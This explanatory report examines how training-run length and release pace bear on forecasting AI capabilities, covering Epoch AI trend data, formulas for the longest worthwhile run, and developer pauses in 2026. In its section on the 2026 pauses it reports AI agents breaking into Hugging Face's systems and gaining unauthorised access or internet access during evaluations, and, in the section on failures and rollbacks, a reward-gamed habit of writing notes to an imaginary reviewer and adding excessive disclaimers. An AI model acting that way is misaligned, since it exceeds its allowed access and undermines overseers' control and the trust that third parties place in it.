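# Training-run length and release pace as a basis for forecasting AI capabilities

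## What happens between the start of a training run and a public release?

People often forecast what AI will be able to do in a year or two by projecting forward how long developers take to train frontier models and how often they release them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available when it appears. Developers of such models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of them publish little about how they work, but outsiders can usually see when a developer announced and released a model, and can sometimes learn or estimate how long the training took.

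Those numbers depend on which events the dates mark, and getting a model from the first experiment to paying customers involves more than training it.

### The stages of development

Work on a model starts well before its main training run. Developers collect and clean the data, and they run smaller experiments to find out which methods are worth trying at full scale. These experiments are expensive. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives rough figures based on press reports for OpenAI's spending on research computing, including both experiments and final runs: about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. On that basis, Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was very likely smaller.

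Pretraining comes next. In this first, long training stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this takes "weeks or months" on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 such chips for GPT-6 Astra, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant.

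Post-training turns the base model into a usable one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, which now makes up most of post-training, it attempts graded tasks, and the training process reinforces whatever earned a good grade. Developers alternate between the two. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model: a small round of imitation, a large round of reinforcement learning, a second round of imitation on the model's own best outputs, then more reinforcement learning.

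Epoch AI estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times more computation in pretraining than in post-training. New reasoning techniques then made it worth using far more in post-training, though how much more is unclear from outside. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* says the best share for post-training is "probably somewhere in the range of 20% - 90%".

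Testing starts before training finishes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks) gives an unusually full account of one case. Anthropic evaluated several of the snapshots it took at various points in training, and also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company for the first time held a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. Staff then received an early version on 24 February 2026.

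One step between the start of a training run and a public release is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff may use versions that customers never get, such as one that complies with any request or one with permission to run code on the company's own servers.

In the last three stages, the developer announces the model by name, may give selected partners or testers limited access, and then makes it generally available, meaning any customer can use it. These stages can look like a single event when a launch goes smoothly. Anthropic stopped at limited access with Mythos Preview, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work.

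### Overlapping stages and shared base models

The stages have an order, but a developer is often in several of them at once. Testing overlaps with training, and staff can start using an early version. A developer can also announce a model before finishing it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already talking publicly about Astra in August 2026 while it paused parts of the work. Work on successive models overlaps too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra, and it restarted its large paused run on 28 August, six days before Astra came out.

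A developer can also skip pretraining and post-train a base model it already has. DeepSeek made R1 this way, from the base model of V3. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. For V3.1, in August 2025, DeepSeek continued pretraining the V3 base model on 840 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it could handle longer inputs, then post-trained the result. These three releases came within about eight months from one full pretraining run, so counting each release as a new run would overcount by two.

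A developer can post-train a model again after its first release without changing its name. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, describes the general-availability version of DeepSeek V4 Flash as a "re-post-trained revision". A third-party listing is weak evidence, but if it is right, early users of V4 Flash had a somewhat different model from the general-availability version.

### Four clocks on an invented timeline

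People mix up four different lengths of time in this process. In the timeline below, the developer, its model Heron 2, and all other names and dates are invented.

| Invented date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2031 | Pretraining of Heron 2 starts |
| 1 July 2031 | Pretraining ends and post-training starts |
| 4 August 2031 | The developer's previous model, Heron 1.5, reaches general availability |
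| 5 September 2031 | Staff start to use an early version of Heron 2 |
| 30 September 2031 | Post-training of Heron 2 ends |
| 14 October 2031 | The developer first speaks publicly of Heron 2 |
| 18 October 2031 | A rival releases its own model, Kestrel 4 |
| 28 October 2031 | Selected partners get access to Heron 2 |
| 3 November 2031 | Pretraining of Heron 3 starts |
| 2 December 2031 | Heron 2 reaches general availability |
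| 2 March 2032 | Heron 2.1 reaches general availability: same base model, new post-training |

**Training duration** is the wall-clock time from the start to the end of a model's main training run. Heron 2's training duration was 120 days, from 3 March to 1 July, if the main run means only pretraining, and 211 days if it also includes post-training. Whether to count post-training mattered little when it was a small part of the work, but it matters more now.

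**Release interval** is the time between two successive releases, either by one developer or by all developers pooled. For Heron's developer, it is 120 days, from Heron 1.5 to Heron 2. Pooling the two companies gives intervals of 75 and 45 days, because Kestrel 4 came out between those releases. The pooled intervals are shorter because they include both companies' releases, not because either company sped up.

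**Internal lag** is the time a developer has a model before the public does. It is commonly measured from either the end of training or the first staff use. If training ends on 30 September and general availability begins on 2 December, the lag is 63 days, but it is 88 days if counted from first staff use on 5 September. Figures for real models differ in the same way. For GPT-4, Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, counts about seven months from the end of pretraining, while *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) states that the model was available inside OpenAI for six months before release.

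**Announcement-to-release lag** is the time from a developer's first public statement about a named model to the day the public can use it. For Heron 2, it is 49 days, from 14 October to 2 December. Treating partner access on 28 October as the release would wrongly give 14 days.

None of the four covers the whole path from the first day of pretraining to general availability, which takes 274 days, or about nine months.

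### Two measures of capability

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score that can be compared with its dates. The score combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Models tend to approach the maximum score on any one benchmark within one to three years, so Epoch uses models tested on several benchmarks to put all 41 on a common scale. Epoch gives more credit for success on harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

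The time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They timed professionals on software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks and fitted p = σ(β(log h − log t)). Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

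A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task a model can handle, not how long it can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR (2026) put the measure's historical error at about a factor of two in each direction and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with the present tasks. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points on it corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon.

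A third quantity, effective compute, describes what goes into a model. It is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the reasoning techniques of 2024 let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining computation. A run that uses them has about ten times the effective compute of an equally large run that does not.

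### The forecasting question

If a model takes M months to train and a developer releases one every N months, what can we infer about capabilities a year or two ahead?

Heron 3 entered pretraining on 3 November 2031, and if it takes the same 274 days as Heron 2, it will reach customers on 3 August 2032. If the path from pretraining to release takes nine months, any model that the developer pretrains from scratch and releases within the next nine months must already be in training. A forecast for next year is therefore mostly about runs that have started or base models that exist, while a forecast for two years out is mostly about runs that nobody has begun.

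Capability is harder to forecast than the number of releases. A developer that releases a model every N months releases 24/N models in two years, or six if N is four. To turn that count into capability, a forecaster also needs the average gain per release, g, in ECI points. The two-year gain is then 24g/N. Neither M nor N determines g, and the training time M doesn't appear in the expression. M would set a minimum for N if a developer could train only one model at a time and had to pretrain each from scratch. But training runs can overlap and models can reuse earlier pretraining, so N can be shorter than M. Heron 2.1, for example, arrived 91 days after Heron 2, though pretraining takes 120 days.

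Version numbers don't supply g either. A generation is a step the developer marks with a new major version, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5, and OpenAI had historically raised training computation about 100-fold with each one. GPT-5 broke this pattern. Many people had expected a model of that name as early as November 2023, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. A forecaster who predicted the correct month but assumed another 100-fold increase would still have been badly wrong about the model's training computation.

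Forecasting when a model will come out thus takes different evidence from forecasting what it can do. The first requires the developer's schedule and some idea of how often such schedules slip. The second requires a trend in capability and may not require considering any particular model. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a time horizon of more than one working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They did not have to name the model or company that would reach it, so one developer's delay would not refute their forecast if another's model arrived in time.

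## How long do frontier training runs last?

The largest pretraining runs whose length is public took about three months. Their length barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and xAI's Grok 3 in 2025, although Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation. The three-month figure leaves out most reinforcement learning, which now makes up a much larger share of training and whose length developers rarely disclose.

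### The arithmetic of a run

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

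Epoch AI lists the training run for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 89 days (about 7.7 million seconds). The cluster therefore averaged 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Reasonable round numbers for the Nvidia H100 chips of the time are a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, which gives 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. At that rate, the run would need about 12,000 chips running continuously.

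If Meta had kept the same cluster running for 178 days, it would have doubled the total to 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With twice as many chips, Meta would have done the same work in 89 days and had the model three months sooner.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. At that rate it doubles about every five months, so doubling the length of a run only matches about five months of growth. A developer can't get a 100-fold increase, OpenAI's historical step from one GPT generation to the next, just by training for longer, which would have taken 24 years on Llama's cluster.

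### Has the length been growing?

Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. At that rate, training time doubles about every two years.

Epoch's sample consists of language models that were among the five largest by training compute when their developers published them. It kept the models released after 2020 for which it had an estimate of training time, which left 38. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time:

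log(training time) = a + b × publication date

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means constant percentage growth, and the slope b gives the 1.4x. Epoch calculated the interval with a bootstrap. It drew 38 models at random from the original 38, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, refitted the line, and repeated this many times. The interval covers the middle 90% of the resulting slopes. It describes how much the slope depends on which models happened to be in the sample. A single model can fall much further from the line than the interval suggests, and resampling cannot account for models whose training times are not public.

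Epoch also publishes the individual figures. The table below shows some of them, with the last column worked out from the two before it.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| PaLM (540B) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 3.9 × 10²² |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 2.1 × 10²² |
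| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch lists six models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and each took between 89 and 104 days to train. If run length had grown 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days, a run would have lasted about 180 days by the time Grok 3 came out, twice as long as Grok 3's actual run. This suggests that most of the growth came before GPT-4, and that forecasters should be wary of assuming another 1.4x next year. It doesn't refute the trend since 2020, because the sample is small and GPT-4's run may have been long for its date.

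A longer training run can use much less computation than a shorter one. Falcon-180B's run lasted twice as long as Llama 3.1-405B's but used a tenth of the computation. Its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, did about as much computation per day as OpenAI had for GPT-3 three years earlier.

The largest models are not always the best, so a trend fitted to the five largest may not hold for the most capable ones. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the largest runs had grown much faster.

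### What "a third of compute growth" means

Longer training time is one of several reasons training compute has grown. Epoch AI fitted a line to each factor for the largest models since 2018 and found that chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x, and training time 1.53x. The training-time figure differs from the 1.4x above because it comes from a different sample.

Epoch then took each factor's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale. For training time, this is:

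log 1.53 ÷ (log 1.41 + log 1.69 + log 1.53) ≈ 0.33

The number of chips accounts for about 41% of the growth in training compute, chip speed for 27%, and run length for the rest. These are shares of logarithmic growth, because the three factors multiply. Together they give growth of about 3.6x a year. Epoch's direct estimate for training compute is higher, at 4.17x, since many models lack one or more of the three figures. Utilisation also seems to have improved, by perhaps 1.1x a year, but Epoch left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

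If training time stopped growing and the other two factors kept growing at the same rate, compute would grow 2.4x a year instead of 3.6x. The largest run would use about a third less compute than on the old trend after one year, and 72% less after three years.

The average since 2018 also obscures a change in how much training time contributed to the growth in compute. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training time rose about sixfold and compute 68-fold, so longer training accounted for 44% of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. It accounted for none of the growth between GPT-4 and Grok 3.

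Forecasts of training compute can still include duration without depending on it much. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses duration as one of six inputs, but treats it the same way in all three scenarios because it affects the results much less than investment does. Across the scenarios, the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 ranges from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a 33-fold difference. A 90-day run would have to be extended to eight years to make as large a difference, and Epoch thinks there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months.

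### How outsiders learn the length of a run

Some developers publish the length of a run or enough details to work it out. For closed models, outsiders must estimate it from reports, remarks by staff and what they can learn about the data centres.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's final training run took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, and probably started in May 2024 and ended in September. Those months alone allow for a run of anywhere from 93 days (31 May to 1 September) to 152 days (1 May to 30 September). The estimate of the cluster's size drew on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

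Multiplying the low estimates of duration and number of chips gives 3.6 million chip-days, and multiplying the high estimates gives 16.5 million, almost five times as many. The two inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller. Duration is the better known of the two, since its high estimate is 1.8 times its low one, compared with 2.5 times for the number of chips.

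The inputs to the equation are often unavailable for newer models. Epoch's list of individual training durations ends in July 2025, and its most recent run near the frontier is Grok 3's. The list has no duration for GPT-5, any Claude model, or any Gemini model after 1.0 Ultra. Anyone who assumes that the models of late 2026 spent three months in pretraining is extrapolating from runs that ended almost two years ago or earlier.

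### The shift towards reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes older figures for run length harder to apply because they leave out post-training. That omission mattered little before the reasoning techniques of 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training for reasoning tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months. Epoch did not expect such growth to last much longer than a year.

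If a developer runs reinforcement learning after pretraining, a large reinforcement-learning stage makes the whole training run longer, even if pretraining time stays the same. The added time depends on the length of the tasks as well as the number of chips, because the model has to attempt each task before the training process can grade it.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because of these time demands. In Epoch's example, the new techniques reduce the pretraining needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

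This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the techniques to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch says that would have taken too long. A large model is slow and expensive to run through practice tasks, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good tasks than it had. It was also under pressure from competitors. Epoch's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and considered this "a big disaster". So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August 2025.

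Epoch inferred this from outside OpenAI, and says the lower cost of running a smaller model may also have played a part. If the inference is right, the schedule limited the amount of training, and anyone who predicted GPT-5's release date from the expected size of the run would have had the causation backwards. Epoch predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6, and OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest so far.

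### Time lost to failures and rollbacks

A run takes longer than the equation implies if the chips stop working on it. In most large runs the chips work in step, so a fault in one can hold up many others. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes.

The developer saves the state of the model at intervals, as a checkpoint, and restarts from the latest one after a failure. If a run stops once for every ten hours of work, and each stop costs an hour in restarting and repeating lost work, then 90 days of computation take 99 days. (These failure rates are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.)

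OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough chips. The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that for the next tenfold increase in scale he would want fault tolerance, the ability to keep going when parts fail.

Runs can lose time even when the hardware works, because the model may learn unwanted behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. A reward meant to encourage honesty had led the model to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and add excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

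In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the rules for grading. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and had to fix those environments before using them in training again. Anthropic did not say that it stopped training for the whole month.

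### The pauses of 2026

Developers also stopped training on purpose in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked the remaining work case by case.

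OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It first described the large run as "planned" and later as "restarted", so it is unclear whether the hold interrupted the run, which would have made it longer, or only delayed its start.

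The new safeguards also require continuing computation. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Reinforcement learning involves running the model a great deal, so a training run consisting entirely of monitored attempts at tasks would take about 20% longer if OpenAI added no chips.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying this was 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start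 on 20 September.

OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A forecaster relying on public statements in mid-October would have thought the pause was in its fourth week, although training had resumed two weeks earlier.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. It covered only the higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models, so it may have changed what the models practised more than how long they trained. The pause lasted several weeks and followed Anthropic's report on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen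 the isolation of its test systems. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning, though some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Smaller-scale research continued, which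 will make up for some but not all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

A late start doesn't change the length of the run, so it wouldn't appear in a table of training durations even if every developer published them. But if Anthropic makes up none of the lost time, a six-week delay postpones the finished model as much as lengthening a 90-day run by almost half.

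## Why might training runs stop getting longer?

A developer that starts training later can use newer chips and better methods, so a very long run risks losing to a rival's shorter run that ends at the same time. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) gave a formula for the longest run worth doing, based on this risk. Their employer, Epoch AI, later used the formula to predict that frontier training runs would stop getting longer around 2027.

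### When to start a run

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish a model by date T. On date S, it spends the whole budget on chips and starts training. Chips become better value over time, so the computation that a dollar's worth of chips can do per year is H(S) = H₀e^(gS), where H₀ is today's value and g is the growth rate. The run lasts T − S years, so the total computation per dollar is:

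F(S) = H(S) × (T − S)

A later start makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. To find the best start date, take the derivative with respect to S:

dF/dS = H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1/g. The developer gets more computation by starting later if the planned run is longer than 1/g, and by starting earlier if it is shorter.

Considering a single day's delay gives the same answer. Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 a year for chips, or about 0.077% a day, based on an estimate that chips' value for money doubles every 2.46 years. Starting a day late takes 1.1% off the length of a 90-day run, so the developer loses far more than it gains from better chips. The same delay takes only 0.05% off a 2,000-day run, which makes waiting worthwhile. The loss and the gain are equal for a run of about 1,300 days, or 3.6 years.

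*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* made a similar argument in 1999. It assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, a calculation that would take more than 26 months on a computer bought today would finish sooner if its owner waited and bought a faster one. The 26 months is the time computing power takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), which is 1/g again. The 1999 paper looked for the earliest finish for a fixed amount of work, whereas Sevilla and colleagues looked for the most work that could be done by a fixed date.

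AI developers rarely have a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues respond to this objection that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model released in any quarter will come from whichever developer chose a run length closest to the best one. This argument holds if the competitors have similar budgets, but a developer with five times as much money as its rivals can choose a poor length and still release the largest model.

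The formula also assumes that the developer buys its chips for this one run. A developer that could rent any number of chips would do best to wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on an enormous cluster. No one can rent that many chips, but developers do keep using their chips after a run ends, so buying late costs less than the formula implies. Renting and reuse both favour shorter runs, so neither undermines 1/g as an upper limit.

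### Adding algorithms and budgets

Chips are not the only thing that improves while a developer waits. Researchers find more efficient algorithms, and investors provide more money. If algorithmic efficiency grows at rate g_S and the budget at rate g_I, the effective compute of a run is proportional to:

e^((g_H + g_S + g_I)S) × (T − S)

Here g_H is the growth rate for chips, which was called g above. The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add, and the best length becomes 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I).

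Sevilla and colleagues used 0.541 for algorithms. It came from a finding that the computation needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, though that was for image recognition rather than language. For budgets they used 1.03. The computation used in large training runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, a rate of 1.31 a year, and they subtracted the part due to better chips. They got the following limits:

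| What the developer gains by waiting | Longest run worth doing |
|---|---|
| Better chips | 3.6 years |
| Better chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Better chips and a larger budget | 9.1 months |
| Better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget | 6.5 months |
| Better chips and a larger budget, with chips added during the run | 3.6 years |
| Better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget, with chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

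Older figures for these cases still circulate. An early version of the calculation for all three factors used 3.84 for budget growth instead of 1.03 and gave 2.5 months. Epoch corrected the table in 2023, but the surrounding text still includes phrases such as "less than 3 months".

### Adding chips during the run

In practice, developers can stop a run, save its state and resume on a larger cluster, and the last two rows of the table allow for this. A developer whose budget keeps growing can then spend new money on chips for a run that has already started.

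The total computation now has two parts. The chips bought at the start work for the whole run, and each later purchase works for whatever time is left:

F(S) = H(S)I(S)(T − S) + ∫ H(u)I′(u)(T − u) du, with u running from S to T

I(S) is the money available at the start of the run, and I′(u) is the rate at which more arrives at time u. Starting later increases the first purchase, but only by money that would have gone into the run anyway. When Sevilla and colleagues take the derivative, the terms in g_I cancel and the limit on run length is again 1/g_H, or 3.6 years.

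Better algorithms bring the limit down again. Epoch added this case in May 2026, assuming that a developer chooses its training method at the start and can't easily change it later. The whole expression is then multiplied by A(S), the efficiency of the algorithms available on the start date. Writing k for g_H + g_I and L for the length of the run, the best length satisfies:

(1 + g_S/k) g_H L + (g_S g_I/k²)(e^(kL) − 1) = 1

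This equation has no closed-form solution for L, but solving it numerically with the rates above gives 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. Growing budgets matter again because the developer spends most of the money late in a long training run, when its method is already old.

Developers sometimes change methods partway through training, especially between pretraining and post-training, so the assumption that the method stays fixed is too strict. But modifying an old run can work less well than starting again. OpenAI kept modifying OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2, throughout training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final code. The new version won 98% of its games against the old one after 20% as much training.

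### The 2025 estimate

In 2025, Epoch AI recalculated the limit for better chips and algorithms using newer rates. It estimated that algorithms improve 3x a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35x a year. The formula needs continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of these multiples:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

The limit on training length is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch extended its trend of 1.4x annual growth in training time to estimate when runs would reach this limit. Its central estimate was May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

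The May 2027 date depends on where the trend line starts. The line puts run length at about four months in February 2025, but Grok 3, which xAI released that month, trained for 90 days. If runs grew 1.4x a year from Grok 3's length, they would reach the 8.6-month limit in about April 2028. If run lengths have stayed flat since GPT-4, as the largest known runs suggest, they may never reach it.

Epoch left budget growth out of its 2025 estimate because developers can add new chips during a run. Its 2026 analysis shows that this omission makes the limit too long. At the 2022 rates, the limit falls from 1.2 years to 10.2 months when the calculation includes both budget growth and added chips. The limit is about 6.6 months if the 2026 equation uses the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets. Epoch's trend line would have reached that length in August 2026.

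The limit is also much less sharp than a single number suggests. Relative to a run of the best length, a run of length L gets gL × e^(1 − gL) as much effective compute for the same money. With the 2025 rates:

| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with 8.6 months |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

A developer gains a lot by lengthening a run from three months to six, but going from six months to 8.6 gains only another 6% and means committing to a method and a design more than two months earlier. Even a small disadvantage to committing early would lead the developer to stop lengthening its runs well short of the limit. But a year-long run would waste very little, so a few runs of that length wouldn't show that the argument is wrong.

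### The uncertain speed of algorithms

Almost 80% of the 2025 growth rate comes from algorithms, the part researchers know least about. Epoch's interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2x to 6x a year. The table below shows how different rates would change the limit on run length, and when Epoch's trend line would reach that limit.

| Algorithms improve each year by | Limit | Date on Epoch's trend line |
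|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12.1 months | May 2028 |
| 3x | 8.6 months | May 2027 |
| 6x | 5.7 months | March 2026 |
| 9x | 4.8 months | August 2025 |

Some evidence supports the faster speeds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given point on it fell. The central estimate was about 6x a year. For only the models with the most efficient algorithms of their time, the estimate was 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x. At 40x a year, the limit on run length would be three months, which is how long the largest known runs already take.

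Other estimates are closer to Epoch's 3x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, including one based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. In that estimate, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x a year and would put the limit at 9.3 months.

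Algorithms also may not improve at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at the computing scale of 2023, to the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformers that modern language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Many of these gains are also much larger for big models than for small ones. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, only about 2.6-fold of a 6,930-fold improvement over 2012–2023 was independent of scale. That would be 1.09x a year, which would allow runs of about two and a half years.

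Frontier developers train at the scale where the larger gains apply, so the limit on their runs is surely shorter than two and a half years. But if most progress comes from a few big discoveries, a developer that delays its run by three months will usually gain very little and occasionally an enormous amount, so it can't plan around the average. Sevilla and colleagues expected uncertainty to shorten runs, because a developer that doesn't know what is coming will avoid tying up its money for long. Uncertainty could also lengthen runs if the developer has no particular breakthrough to wait for.

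### Do developers behave this way?

In spring 2023, a student research project under Epoch's mentorship tested the model on real training runs. The project started with 746 runs but could use only 95, mostly because the records for the others didn't include a duration. The longest, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. This ruled out the strictest limit at the time, 5.4 months, but was consistent with all the others and with the corrected limit of 6.5 months.

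The model did worse at explaining how developers chose the length of their runs. If they were waiting for better chips, they should have been using new ones, but the average run used chips released 2.5 years earlier, which roughly halved the computing speed a developer got for its money. The chips' average age was the same among runs longer than 100 hours, and three years among runs using more than 10²⁰ FLOP. Developers who started earlier to train for longer should also have had worse chips than others training in the same year. The project found this pattern only in 2016, for which it had just four runs.

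Longer runs also got much more computation per dollar, so most developers could have done better on that measure by training for longer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because computation per dollar is the speed of the chips per dollar multiplied by the length of the run. It will rise with length almost automatically when some runs last hours and others months. The model is also meant only to set a maximum, so runs far below it are no surprise.

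The project also asked researchers how they made these decisions. Many didn't reply or couldn't discuss it, but members of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, said hardware and software progress was too hard to predict for anyone to plan around it in this way. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer that postpones a three-month run by a few weeks will usually end up with the same chips.

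The students were more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that it wouldn't in future. They still thought its limits were plausible. They extended the trend in each year's longest run to get their own rough estimate of 6.6 months for 2030.

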